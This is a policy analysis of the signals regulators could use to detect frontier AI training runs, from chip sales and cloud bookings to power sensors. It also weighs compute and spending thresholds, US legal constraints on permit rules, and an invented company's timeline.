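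Data centres that analysts have not found are a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, so much of the rest is probably in data centres of less than 100 megawatts. Some data centres are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Especially little is known about future sites in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

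Even a well-documented site may be serving customers rather than training a model, and analysts often can't tell who is renting it or how much of it they rent. A training run on an existing cluster gives no warning of this kind.

### Chips

A chip seller knows what each customer has ordered before it delivers anything, but the public sees only totals, and only later. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* come from companies' financial reports, comments to investors, analysts and the press. Most of the 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The figures for Nvidia are the most reliable, because the company has disclosed some of its sales, and those for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least reliable.

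Financial accounts also lag behind deliveries. Nvidia had begun shipping its newest chips, Rubin, by the autumn of 2026, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its latest financial quarter in July. The computing capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a six-month-old figure understates current quarterly sales by a factor of about 1.6. The time needed to install delivered chips offsets part of this lag. *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are ready for installation, and Epoch AI assumes that they begin operating about a quarter after their sale.

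Estimates of total chip shipments are too coarse to reveal a single project. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's tensor processing units in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If the true figure were one and a half times as high, the estimate would have missed the equivalent of a million H100s, enough for ten clusters at the threshold in Biden's executive order.

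Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. But World Trade Atlas, a trade data website, notes that the codes on customs forms cannot separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. An analyst therefore needs other evidence to identify which shipments contain AI chips.

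Individual records can be much more exact. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into multimillion-dollar contracts. C4ADS counted only chips named in a document and considers its total almost certainly too low. Records like these can show that a particular institution is buying chips without showing that it has enough for a frontier run.

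Knowing who bought the chips still leaves the question of who uses them. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, while Google and Meta own huge numbers and divide them among their AI laboratories, other products and, in Google's case, outside customers. The ranges in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 reflect this:

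| Developer | Computing capacity in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20.2 million by then, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, so these five developers were using around 30% of the total. Someone who knew only that a company had bought a lot of AI chips would usually be wrong to assume they were for a frontier developer. Frontier developers also use chips to serve their users, not only to develop models. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about equally between serving users and research and development, which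 includes training.

### Hiring

Companies advertise jobs months before anyone starts work, and they describe the work in some detail. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the vacancies at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. OpenAI had 21 vacancies related to designing its own chips. Anthropic had none, but it was seeking engineers to oversee data centres that other firms would build and three lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts. Both companies were recruiting people to build the simulated tasks used to train models through reinforcement learning.

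These advertisements are good evidence of a company's strategy but poor evidence of a particular training run. Part of the reason, Denain and Hutcheson explain, is that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none, and a team with 20 vacancies may be large and growing or may not exist yet. A regulator who counted vacancies would also be measuring sales hiring more than research, which made up only 12% of Anthropic's vacancies and 7% of OpenAI's, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%.

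A more basic problem is that the size of a training run depends on chips and time. Much the same team can start a run on 10,000 chips or 100,000, so even a complete staff list would leave the training compute unknown. Job advertisements and workers' profiles are better suited to studying the American AI workforce as a whole, which is how *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses them.

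Job titles can also make safety work look dangerous. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported on alarming advertisements from Anthropic for specialists in particular kinds of catastrophic harm. The company explained that it hires such people to test its models and strengthen their defences before release, and that it names the exact harm in the title to attract the right candidates. An official looking for signs of a dangerous project might therefore single out the developer spending the most on preventing harm.

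Visa records and researchers' moves have similar weaknesses. The US government publishes data on employers' applications to hire skilled foreign workers, including job titles and wages, but a title like "research engineer" fits almost any AI project. A start-up that hires a well-known expert on pre-training is probably ambitious, but it may not be able to pay for the chips.

Changes in hiring over time may be more useful than any single job advertisement. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a public archive now records OpenAI's and Anthropic's vacancies every day. If a little-known company suddenly advertised for people to run a very large cluster, a regulator would have reason to ask about its plans, though hiring alone would justify little more than that.

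### Data

Website owners can see some data collection as it happens. Their servers log visits from crawlers (programs that copy web pages), and many crawlers identify the company that runs them. But a company may be crawling the web to build a search engine or look up answers for its users, rather than to train a model. A developer can also download an existing archive of the web without visiting the original sites.

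Publishers know when they license their articles to an AI company, and some announce it. But a licence may cover several models over several years, and the smallest may use the same text as the largest.

Suppose an outsider somehow learned that a developer had assembled a dataset of 15 trillion word fragments. At six operations per weight per fragment, processing it once would take 9 × 10^23 operations for a model with 10 billion weights and 1.8 × 10^26 for a model with 2 trillion. Only the larger model would cross California's threshold, so the outsider could not tell from the dataset's size alone whether the project would cross it.

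Purchases of expert-written material reveal more about what a model is for. A supplier that sells a developer thousands of difficult chemistry problems knows which ability the developer cares about, perhaps months before the model has it. The developer may have an innocent reason for buying them, such as testing a model or teaching it which questions to refuse. Outsiders see little of this trade. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 vacancies at xAI for people to produce or label data, and none dedicated to labelling at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. They believe other laboratories also depend on such work but outsource it or recruit less visibly.

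### Bookings and network traffic

A cloud provider has much better evidence of a training run's scale than outside observers do, and has it before the run begins. When a customer reserves a cluster, the provider knows the type and number of chips and the length of the reservation. The only other figure it needs to calculate the training compute is the fraction of peak speed the chips will achieve. If a customer books 100,000 H100s for 60 days, for example, a single run at the usual 30 to 50% of peak speed would use between 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^26 operations.

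The provider can't tell from the booking whether the customer will use the cluster for a single training run, divide it among many experiments, or serve a popular product. If a newcomer wants a large cluster for two months, training is more likely than serving, because a product needs computing for as long as it has users. An established developer may rent capacity for years and switch it between training and serving at any time, so its bookings don't show when a run will start.

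*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers recognising large training runs by their size, since few other workloads use thousands of chips for many days. It rates the method's feasibility as low for checking a treaty, because a government would in effect be the only customer and could split a large job into smaller ones. The method should work better for a commercial provider that knows its customers.

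The direction of traffic between chips may help show whether they are training a model or serving it to users. The presence of traffic inside a server may not be enough, because both activities spread a model over several chips that constantly exchange data. When someone uses a model, data pass through its layers from first to last. Training also involves comparing the output with the desired result and sending corrections back from the last layer to the first. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes a network in which data could move only forwards between two groups of chips, which would allow use and block training. The operator would probably need specially designed equipment, and it is unclear whether anyone could get around the restriction.

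*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would declare what work the cluster had done and, if an inspector asked, would have to show that this work matched the recorded traffic. Inspectors could then check declarations without placing sensors on each chip, but the design is only schematic so far.

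### Power draw during the run

Training and serving also draw power in different patterns. Users' requests arrive in bursts, and *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) describes how a chip that serves them can swing between near-idle and near-peak power. Training repeats the same cycle for every batch of data, so its power draw rises and falls regularly.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tests whether an outsider can recognise that rhythm. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200 chip with a Rogowski probe, a loop that fits around a cable. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their software separated training, use and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered before. Weight updates seemed especially easy to recognise.

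They took 10 million readings a second but found most of the useful signal below about 20,000 cycles a second, so equipment that took a little over 40,000 readings a second could in principle capture it. An ordinary electricity meter could not, because it typically reports an average over several minutes.

The 97% applies to operators who are not hiding anything, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested attempts at disguise separately. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector designed with disguise in mind. It is trained only on the operator's declared work, here idling and serving users, and flags anything else, so the designer doesn't have to guess how an operator might cheat. With 23.4 hours of recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator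 alternated training with declared work, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector could avoid most of them by monitoring a random sample of chips. If a secret run used a tenth of the cluster, a sample of 50 chips would include at least one from the run 99.5% of the time and would produce about six false alarms an hour. The inspector could then ignore brief alarms and investigate those that persisted. This works only if the operator cannot keep the secret run away from the monitored chips.

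Kimpson also found that incomplete or corrupt recordings of the declared work can undermine the method. The operator supplies that work, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording from the start. Even an honest company could set off alarms if it began to serve a new kind of model, because the chips' power draw could look unfamiliar until the company had declared the change and the inspector had recorded it.

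Inspectors might prefer to measure a whole data centre's power use from outside, so that they don't need access to the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores this with a simulation in which one dominant job runs alongside smaller training jobs. Its detector tracks the rhythm of the dominant job's power use as it slowly drifts. The paper also considers what an operator would have to give up to hide the rhythm, and which other kinds of work produce a similar one. A real data centre may be less orderly than the simulated one.

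Chips also produce readings of their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that operators can collect without slowing the chips down. It covers 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else, along with 40 jobs that used existing models and 19 unrelated to machine learning. Collecting more detailed readings can slow the work greatly. The paper cites WAVE, a system by Xu and colleagues that identified types of model use with 87 to 93% accuracy but added 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. A cloud provider could routinely collect the readings that don't slow the chips, but a regulator would need some assurance that the operator had not altered them.

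Reinforcement learning may cause more trouble for all these methods than deliberate disguise does. During a reinforcement learning run, many of the chips generate answers for software to grade, which is the same kind of computation as serving users. A system that looks for weight updates might detect only the chips that perform them. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, a monitor designed for pre-training could miss a growing share of the work that makes models dangerous.

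Someone also has to install and guard the sensors. In the MIRI draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, and they admit that inspections could leak sensitive information. A company might accept this access and risk under a treaty meant to prevent extinction, but they would be a heavy burden just to check that someone had filed a notice.

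The table compares the signals, with "early" measured from the start of the main training run.

| Signal | How early | How precise | Cost to the observed party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid applications and permits | Often a year or more for a new site; no warning for an existing one | Good on planned power, poor on who will use it and why | Almost none, since the company files them anyway |
| Satellite images | More than a year for a large new site | Power usually within a factor of 1.4; nothing about use | None |
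| Chip sales and customs records | Months for the seller; often too late for the public | Totals within a factor of about 1.5; much worse for a single project | Low for totals, higher if sellers must name customers |
| Job advertisements and visas | Months or years, with no link to a starting date | Shows the kind of work, not the scale | Almost none |
| Data licences, crawling and expert-written material | Months | May reveal intended abilities; the same dataset can fit runs that differ 200-fold | Low, though disclosure may expose product plans |
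| Cloud bookings | Weeks or months | Maximum training compute within a factor of about two; purpose uncertain | Some loss of confidentiality |
| Recorded network traffic | None; inspectors check after the work is done | Could expose false declarations, but is still a design | New equipment and some risk to secrets |
| Power sensors on chips | None; detection takes seconds once training starts | 97% or better in small experiments; weaker if recordings are corrupt | Physical access for inspectors and a risk of leaks |

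## Projects wrongly caught and projects missed

Sensors and records help officials only with projects that the law covers. An earlier trigger or a lower threshold covers more dangerous projects, but it usually also covers more projects that don't need oversight.

### How many models will pass a fixed threshold

Most of the evidence on overreach comes from a forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) of how many models developers will have released above several thresholds by the end of each year. The table gives the forecast's 90% ranges, with medians in brackets.

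| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 32–64 (45) | 51–119 (77) | 103–306 (165) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 3–11 (7) | 12–38 (24) | 45–148 (81) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0–5 (2) | 9–56 (27) |

Kumar and Manning start their forecast from all the computing used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the year's training compute. The size of the largest run is especially uncertain. In most past years it took between 10% and 50% of the year's training compute, and if its share is smaller, more developers can train at the same scale.

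The method reproduces the real counts for 2020 to 2023 within its ranges, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted it to data from those years. The count in April 2025 is a better test. Epoch AI then knew of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Developers had released six of the 30 in the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, which is within the forecast range. The figures for 2026 are harder to check because many developers don't publish their training compute.

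The forecast could be too low because its database includes only notable models, though the database probably omits few near the frontier. It could also be too high because it assumes a 40% share, and Denain and Wu's figures suggest that OpenAI's share was much smaller in 2024. If developers keep moving computing power from final runs to experiments and serving customers, fewer models will cross the thresholds.

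The totals also overstate the yearly workload, because they include every model since the first. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 and 34 above 10^26. The number of developers would be smaller, since one developer may release several models a year.

Whether covering the extra models is overreach depends on the rule's purpose. If 10^26 operations can produce a model that helps someone build a weapon, the fiftieth such model is as dangerous as the first, unless defences have improved. If the rule is meant to give officials an early look at new abilities, they will find little new in most of the later models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That tenfold increase would only halve the number of models covered at the end of 2028, according to the median forecast.

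A threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers any new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models in each year from 2025 to 2028, although the ranges run from 6 to 35. An agency could plan its staffing around that. But a developer needs to know the threshold before it starts training, and the largest run may be a rival's secret, so the agency would have to publish a figure every few months. A project could also fall outside the rule because a competitor had trained a larger model, even though the smaller model would be just as capable as before.

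### Why most early notices would concern harmless projects

Such forecasts count finished models. A trigger that applies earlier, when officials know less, will catch many organisations that never train a frontier model.

In an invented example, 1,000 organisations reserve a large cluster in a year, and ten of them are planning a frontier run. A trigger based on reservations flags nine of those ten, but also 99 of the other 990. The agency receives 108 notices, about 92% of them from organisations with no frontier project. Although the trigger classifies 90% of each group correctly, most notices are false alarms because organisations without a frontier project far outnumber those with one.

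A later trigger, such as an approved budget for one very large run, might catch the same nine projects but only 1% of the others. The agency would then receive about 19 notices, nearly half of them from frontier projects. Most of the frontier projects may be harmless too. If three of the nine would produce a dangerous model without oversight, and none of the other organisations would, then about 3% of the early notices and 16% of the later ones would concern a dangerous project.

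Ninety-nine needless notices would be a small burden if each were a short email, but the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required about 333 hours of work a year from each company. For 99 organisations, that comes to about 33,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about 17 people, and officials would also have to read what they wrote. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests reducing the similar problem of unnecessary audits by letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly. Under a similar rule for notices, a cloud company with an obvious explanation for its cluster could get an exemption within days.

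### What an early duty costs a harmless developer

Waiting for permission can cost a developer far more than the paperwork does. A developer that rents 10,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each and leaves them idle for 90 days loses about $43 million. This is close to the worst case, because developers can often use the chips for something else while they wait. An established company can use them to serve its customers, but a start-up may have no customers and is living on its investors' money, so the same delay does it more damage.

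Fixed costs also favour large companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups without the capacity for even a light audit might decide not to launch a product. In principle a high threshold protects them, and checking that a project falls below it can be easy. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of existing models, calculates that its larger model used 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold. This protection will weaken as cheaper computing lets smaller companies afford larger training runs.

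Early notices could also leak to competitors. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company can give confidential information to a government at little risk if the government has good security. An agency that holds every frontier developer's plans would need especially strong security, because one break-in would expose them all. Brundage and colleagues propose that some auditors see the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The agency could review experimental results the same way and keep only the planned total and dates in its own files.

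### Whether a permit rule would survive in an American court

In the United States, a developer could challenge an early duty as a restriction on free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* how a permit scheme might survive such a challenge. Scher works at MIRI, which wants governments to ban large training runs, so the obstacles they concede deserve particular attention.

The First Amendment, which protects speech, may not apply at all. It does not cover hardware, so a duty to register chips should raise few problems, but software is a harder case. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, an academic challenged a rule that required a licence to export an encryption program, and a district court agreed in 1996 that the code was speech. An appeals court later declined to extend that reasoning to object code, the version meant for machines, and the case never became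 binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which people cannot read.

If the amendment does apply, a permit requirement is a *prior restraint*, meaning that it prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts nearly always reject the classic kind, an order not to publish something. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government lost because it had not shown that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It could hardly show that about a model nobody has trained. But courts are more lenient towards licensing schemes, which they call *administrative* prior restraints, if the scheme has four safeguards:

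- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- prompt decisions
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify any refusal

A scheme may not even need these if it ignores the content of speech and regulates only its time, place and manner.

Mark and Scher focus mainly on permission to release a model. Permission to train one is easier to defend in one respect, because there is no output yet and officials would examine the size of the run and the security of the data centre. The fourth safeguard is harder to satisfy, because before training the government has little evidence about the model to justify a refusal. Congress could ease this by allowing refusals only on grounds that officials can prove at that stage, such as poor protection against theft.

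A judge might still find that the scheme regulates content, since many safety tests check whether a model will write dangerous text. The scheme would then face *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it. Meeting that test is difficult but possible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an organisation from teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect this precedent to help more with biological weapons than with loss of control over AI, which some courts may find too abstract.

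The scheme would also fail without clear authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required such authority for rules of major economic or political significance, and Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would qualify. They find no existing statute that gives an agency the power to require licenses. The Defense Production Act, on which Biden's order relied, might support a duty to report large training runs, but it is a poor basis for stopping a model's release.

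An agency with clear authority could still be too slow. A significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, then 30 to 180 days open to public comment, and up to 90 more days in a second review. These steps could take about a year, not counting the time needed to write the rule, and a technical threshold might be out of date by then. Congress could shorten the process by exempting the agency from the White House reviews.

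A notice requirement is easier to defend because it requires a company to disclose information but does not stop it from acting. Bommasani and colleagues explain that courts are more likely to accept compelled disclosure if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not unduly burdensome. A planned number of operations should pass that test. Requiring a company to predict the catastrophes its model might cause would be more vulnerable to legal challenge.

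### Why training compute is a weaker guide than it was

Training compute became the usual trigger while developers were improving models mainly by enlarging the pre-training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that this suited regulators because very large runs needed scarce chips and power, only a few rich companies could afford them, and developers could roughly predict the resulting performance. A threshold becomes less informative whenever developers find other ways to improve a model, even if larger runs still work. When Caputo was writing in January 2025, some reports suggested that larger runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, but Grok-3 passed 10^26 operations the following month, and models have improved a great deal since.

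Post-training is one of those ways. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 people in the industry thought it had grown to 10 to 20% of a model's training compute. The laws in force would include this growth because they count post-training, but they would still count every operation equally. An operation spent on reinforcement learning may improve a model more than one spent on pre-training.

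A count of training operations excludes the computing a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 worked through problems before answering and did better when it had more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives an illustrative example, not a measured result, in which extra computing during use lets a model trained with 10^24 operations match one that would otherwise need 10^26. Users can also make a model more capable by connecting it to tools and a lasting memory. A developer cannot fully predict any of this before training, so an early trigger can't include it.

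A company that starts with an openly released base model skips the large pre-training run, so a trigger tied to that run never applies to it. Under the European Commission's one-third guideline for modified models, a company would not have to give notice if it added 9 × 10^24 operations, almost 30 times the computing used for GPT-3, to a model that originally took 3 × 10^25.

Specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. ESM3, a model of proteins, was trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway. Biden's order would have covered a model of this size through its lower threshold for biological data. But legislators can set such thresholds only if they know in advance which fields are dangerous, and some models need so little computing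 that no practical threshold would catch them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of a drug-discovery tool that found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours when researchers had it look for toxic molecules.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The same article cites estimates that algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

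Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these points. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats the threshold as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do, and Ansari would also keep it for that purpose. Test results indicate danger more directly than planned compute does, but they come too late to trigger an early duty. The definition of frontier AI used by Brundage and colleagues also comes too late, because it depends on a system's performance being at most a year behind the best.

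Setting the threshold below the level that causes concern would allow for later improvements, but it would again catch harmless projects. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would raise the number of models covered at the end of 2026 from 24 to 77. Adding separate triggers for biological models and for heavily modified open models would catch fewer harmless projects than lowering the threshold, provided officials can describe those cases precisely.

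### Developers who avoid the trigger on purpose

Developers can also evade a trigger by dividing a project, moving it to another country, misreporting it or obtaining chips illegally. Misreporting is a particular concern because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, governments rely on developers' own figures for training compute. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Many published nothing, so outsiders could not tell whether those companies were exempt or breaking the law.

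Export controls on AI chips show how a restriction on hardware can fail. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026), which covers a hearing on 3 December, reports that Huang now believes people are smuggling computers that contain Nvidia's chips. A manufacturer knows its customers well but can lose track of the chips when those customers resell them. A register of chip purchases would have the same weakness unless each new owner also had to report.

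Smuggling does not show that anyone has secretly trained a frontier model. The purchases that C4ADS traced in Chinese records were far too small for a frontier run. Smugglers also have a stronger motive to hide than most developers would under a notice rule. Export controls can deny a buyer the chips, whereas a notice rule requires only some paperwork, so few companies would risk prosecution to avoid it. A rule that could delay or forbid a run would give developers a much stronger reason to hide.

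### Using the developer as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or "plans to spend" that much in the current one. American law already regulates many banks and insurers by size, partly because their products change too quickly for rules about each one.

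They argue that spending is easier to define than training compute. Whoever writes a compute rule has to decide whether to count failed runs, the computing used to generate training data, and any learning that continues after release. The rule may also have to cover a small model whose design came from a larger, regulated one. Companies can exploit each of these choices, and states may make them differently. The list of the biggest spenders also changes more slowly than the methods they use.

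Another argument is that some risks do not come from a single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm, hire someone who sabotages its security, or combine two models that are dangerous only together. A rule about the company can address all of these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan also oppose making dangerous abilities the trigger for oversight, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

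The sample statute would apply earlier in a project than the laws in force, since a plan to spend is enough. But it counts spending by calendar year, which creates gaps. A company that decided in March 2027 to spend $3 billion in 2028 might have no duties until January. A company that spent $900 million in each of two years would never have any. The definition also requires an "express or foreseeable aim" of building a model with a broad range of human-like abilities. Officials might therefore still have to argue about purpose, although the word "foreseeable" would make their case easier.

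The main objection is that the trigger misses newcomers. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of a developer's size because small organisations can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Some leading AI companies have few employees for their importance, and a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. The spending test partly answers this criticism because it counts only spending on advanced AI research. It would also catch a new company that had raised $2 billion and planned to spend it within the year. But it would miss one that reached the frontier cheaply by using other developers' published methods or an open base model.

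Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, and that they have no very good answer to this. They argue that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks that justify separate rules. They are less worried about companies dividing their spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious.

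Legislators can combine the spending and compute triggers. A law that covers any developer meeting either test will miss fewer projects than a law with only one test, but it will catch more harmless ones. Requiring both tests has the opposite effect. The FRONTIER Act requires both and adds a revenue test, so it will seldom burden a small company but will miss some newcomers. For a duty that imposes little burden, such as notice, it makes more sense to cover developers that meet either test.

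### Weighing the errors at each rung

The balance between the two errors depends on what the duty costs and how much harm it can prevent. A duty is worth imposing on a group of projects if:

share of projects that are dangerous × harm prevented per dangerous project > cost per project

The table applies this to three duties, using invented figures except for the $43 million cost of leaving 10,000 chips idle for 90 days.

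| Duty | Cost per project | Harm prevented per dangerous project | Smallest share of dangerous projects that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | $50,000 | $10 million | 0.5% |
| Inspection | $2 million | $50 million | 4% |
| Permission, with a 90-day wait | $43 million | $200 million | 22% |

In the earlier example, 3% of the projects caught by the early trigger were dangerous, compared with 16% of those caught by the later one. Requiring notice is worthwhile at either point, but inspection is worthwhile only at the later one. Neither trigger justifies making every project it catches wait for permission. Officials would first need better evidence, such as tests of a base model, to narrow the group to projects more likely to be dangerous.

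Registration and basic record-keeping, like notice, cost little compared with the rest of a frontier project. A prohibition is at the other extreme, because the developer of a harmless model loses everything it would have earned and the public loses the model's benefits.

The result depends heavily on how much harm is prevented. If a permit requirement would prevent $10 billion of harm per dangerous project instead of $200 million, it would be justified when only 0.4% of projects were dangerous, and officials could reasonably impose it at the early trigger. MIRI will therefore get a different answer from the same formula than people who think the likely harm is smaller, or that officials would often fail to prevent it. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to settle the disagreement.

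The $10 million in the first row also leaves out the value of later inspections and refusals that depend on a notice. Including that value favours a broad trigger for notice, even if most notices turn out to be useless.

Several proposals already use different thresholds for different duties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Three of the four, including MIRI's, require licensing or monitoring at one level of training compute and ban runs a hundred times larger. Two of those three set the lower threshold at 10^25 FLOP and the ban at 10^27. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 51 and 119 released models will have passed the first threshold by the end of 2026, and at most five will have passed the second. A licensing system at 10^25 would therefore already affect many developers, while requiring only a simple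 notice at that level would put little burden on them.

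## One hypothetical project tested at each step

Tarnmoor, an invented company, is based in California, employs some researchers in New York and earns $600 million a year from software built on other companies' models. It plans to build its first frontier model, which it hopes to sell in the United States and Europe. The large pre-training run will use 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and the run will achieve 40% of that peak.

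### How fast the run reaches the thresholds

The cluster's peak speed is 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of peak it performs 4 × 10^19 per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day.

| Training compute | Time since the start | Why the figure matters |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | MIRI's draft treaty bans larger runs |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | The EU presumes that the model is highly capable |
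| 10^26 FLOP | 28.9 days | The American state laws use this threshold |
| 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 90 days | The run ends |

If a rule applied only after a run crossed the threshold, officials would miss the first three days of this run under the EU's threshold and the first four weeks under the states'. They would then have 87 or 61 days before it ended. A larger cluster would leave them much less time. With a million chips that worked together equally well, Tarnmoor could finish the same run in nine days, about six days after passing the states' threshold of 10^26.

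Tarnmoor can forecast the total more than a year before the run. Once it orders the chips, it knows their number and speed. Even at 30% of peak, the low end of the usual range, any job that occupies the whole cluster for more than 39 days will pass 10^26. Later it chooses a model with 2.6 trillion weights and a dataset of 20 trillion word fragments, which gives a second estimate: 6 × 2.6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 3.1 × 10^26. If the true total were 30% lower, the largest error the European Commission accepts, it would still be 2.2 × 10^26, well above every threshold.

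### A realistic timeline

Tarnmoor first needs power. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) puts the power of xAI's first large cluster at about 300 megawatts for roughly 230,000 chips. Tarnmoor needs about 130 megawatts at the same power per chip. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build in most of the United States, but the average wait for power is four years. Tarnmoor avoids most of that wait by renting from a landlord who applied for a connection years ago. It signs the lease on 11 January 2027, and the landlord finishes the roof 18 months later. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, so the site opens in December 2028.

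Chips take less time. *JPMorgan's Big NVIDIA Update* (Saleem) quotes an analyst who described the wait for an earlier generation as "quarters, not months", and NVIDIA (2026) told investors that it still faced supply constraints. Tarnmoor orders its chips on 3 January 2028 for delivery from October.

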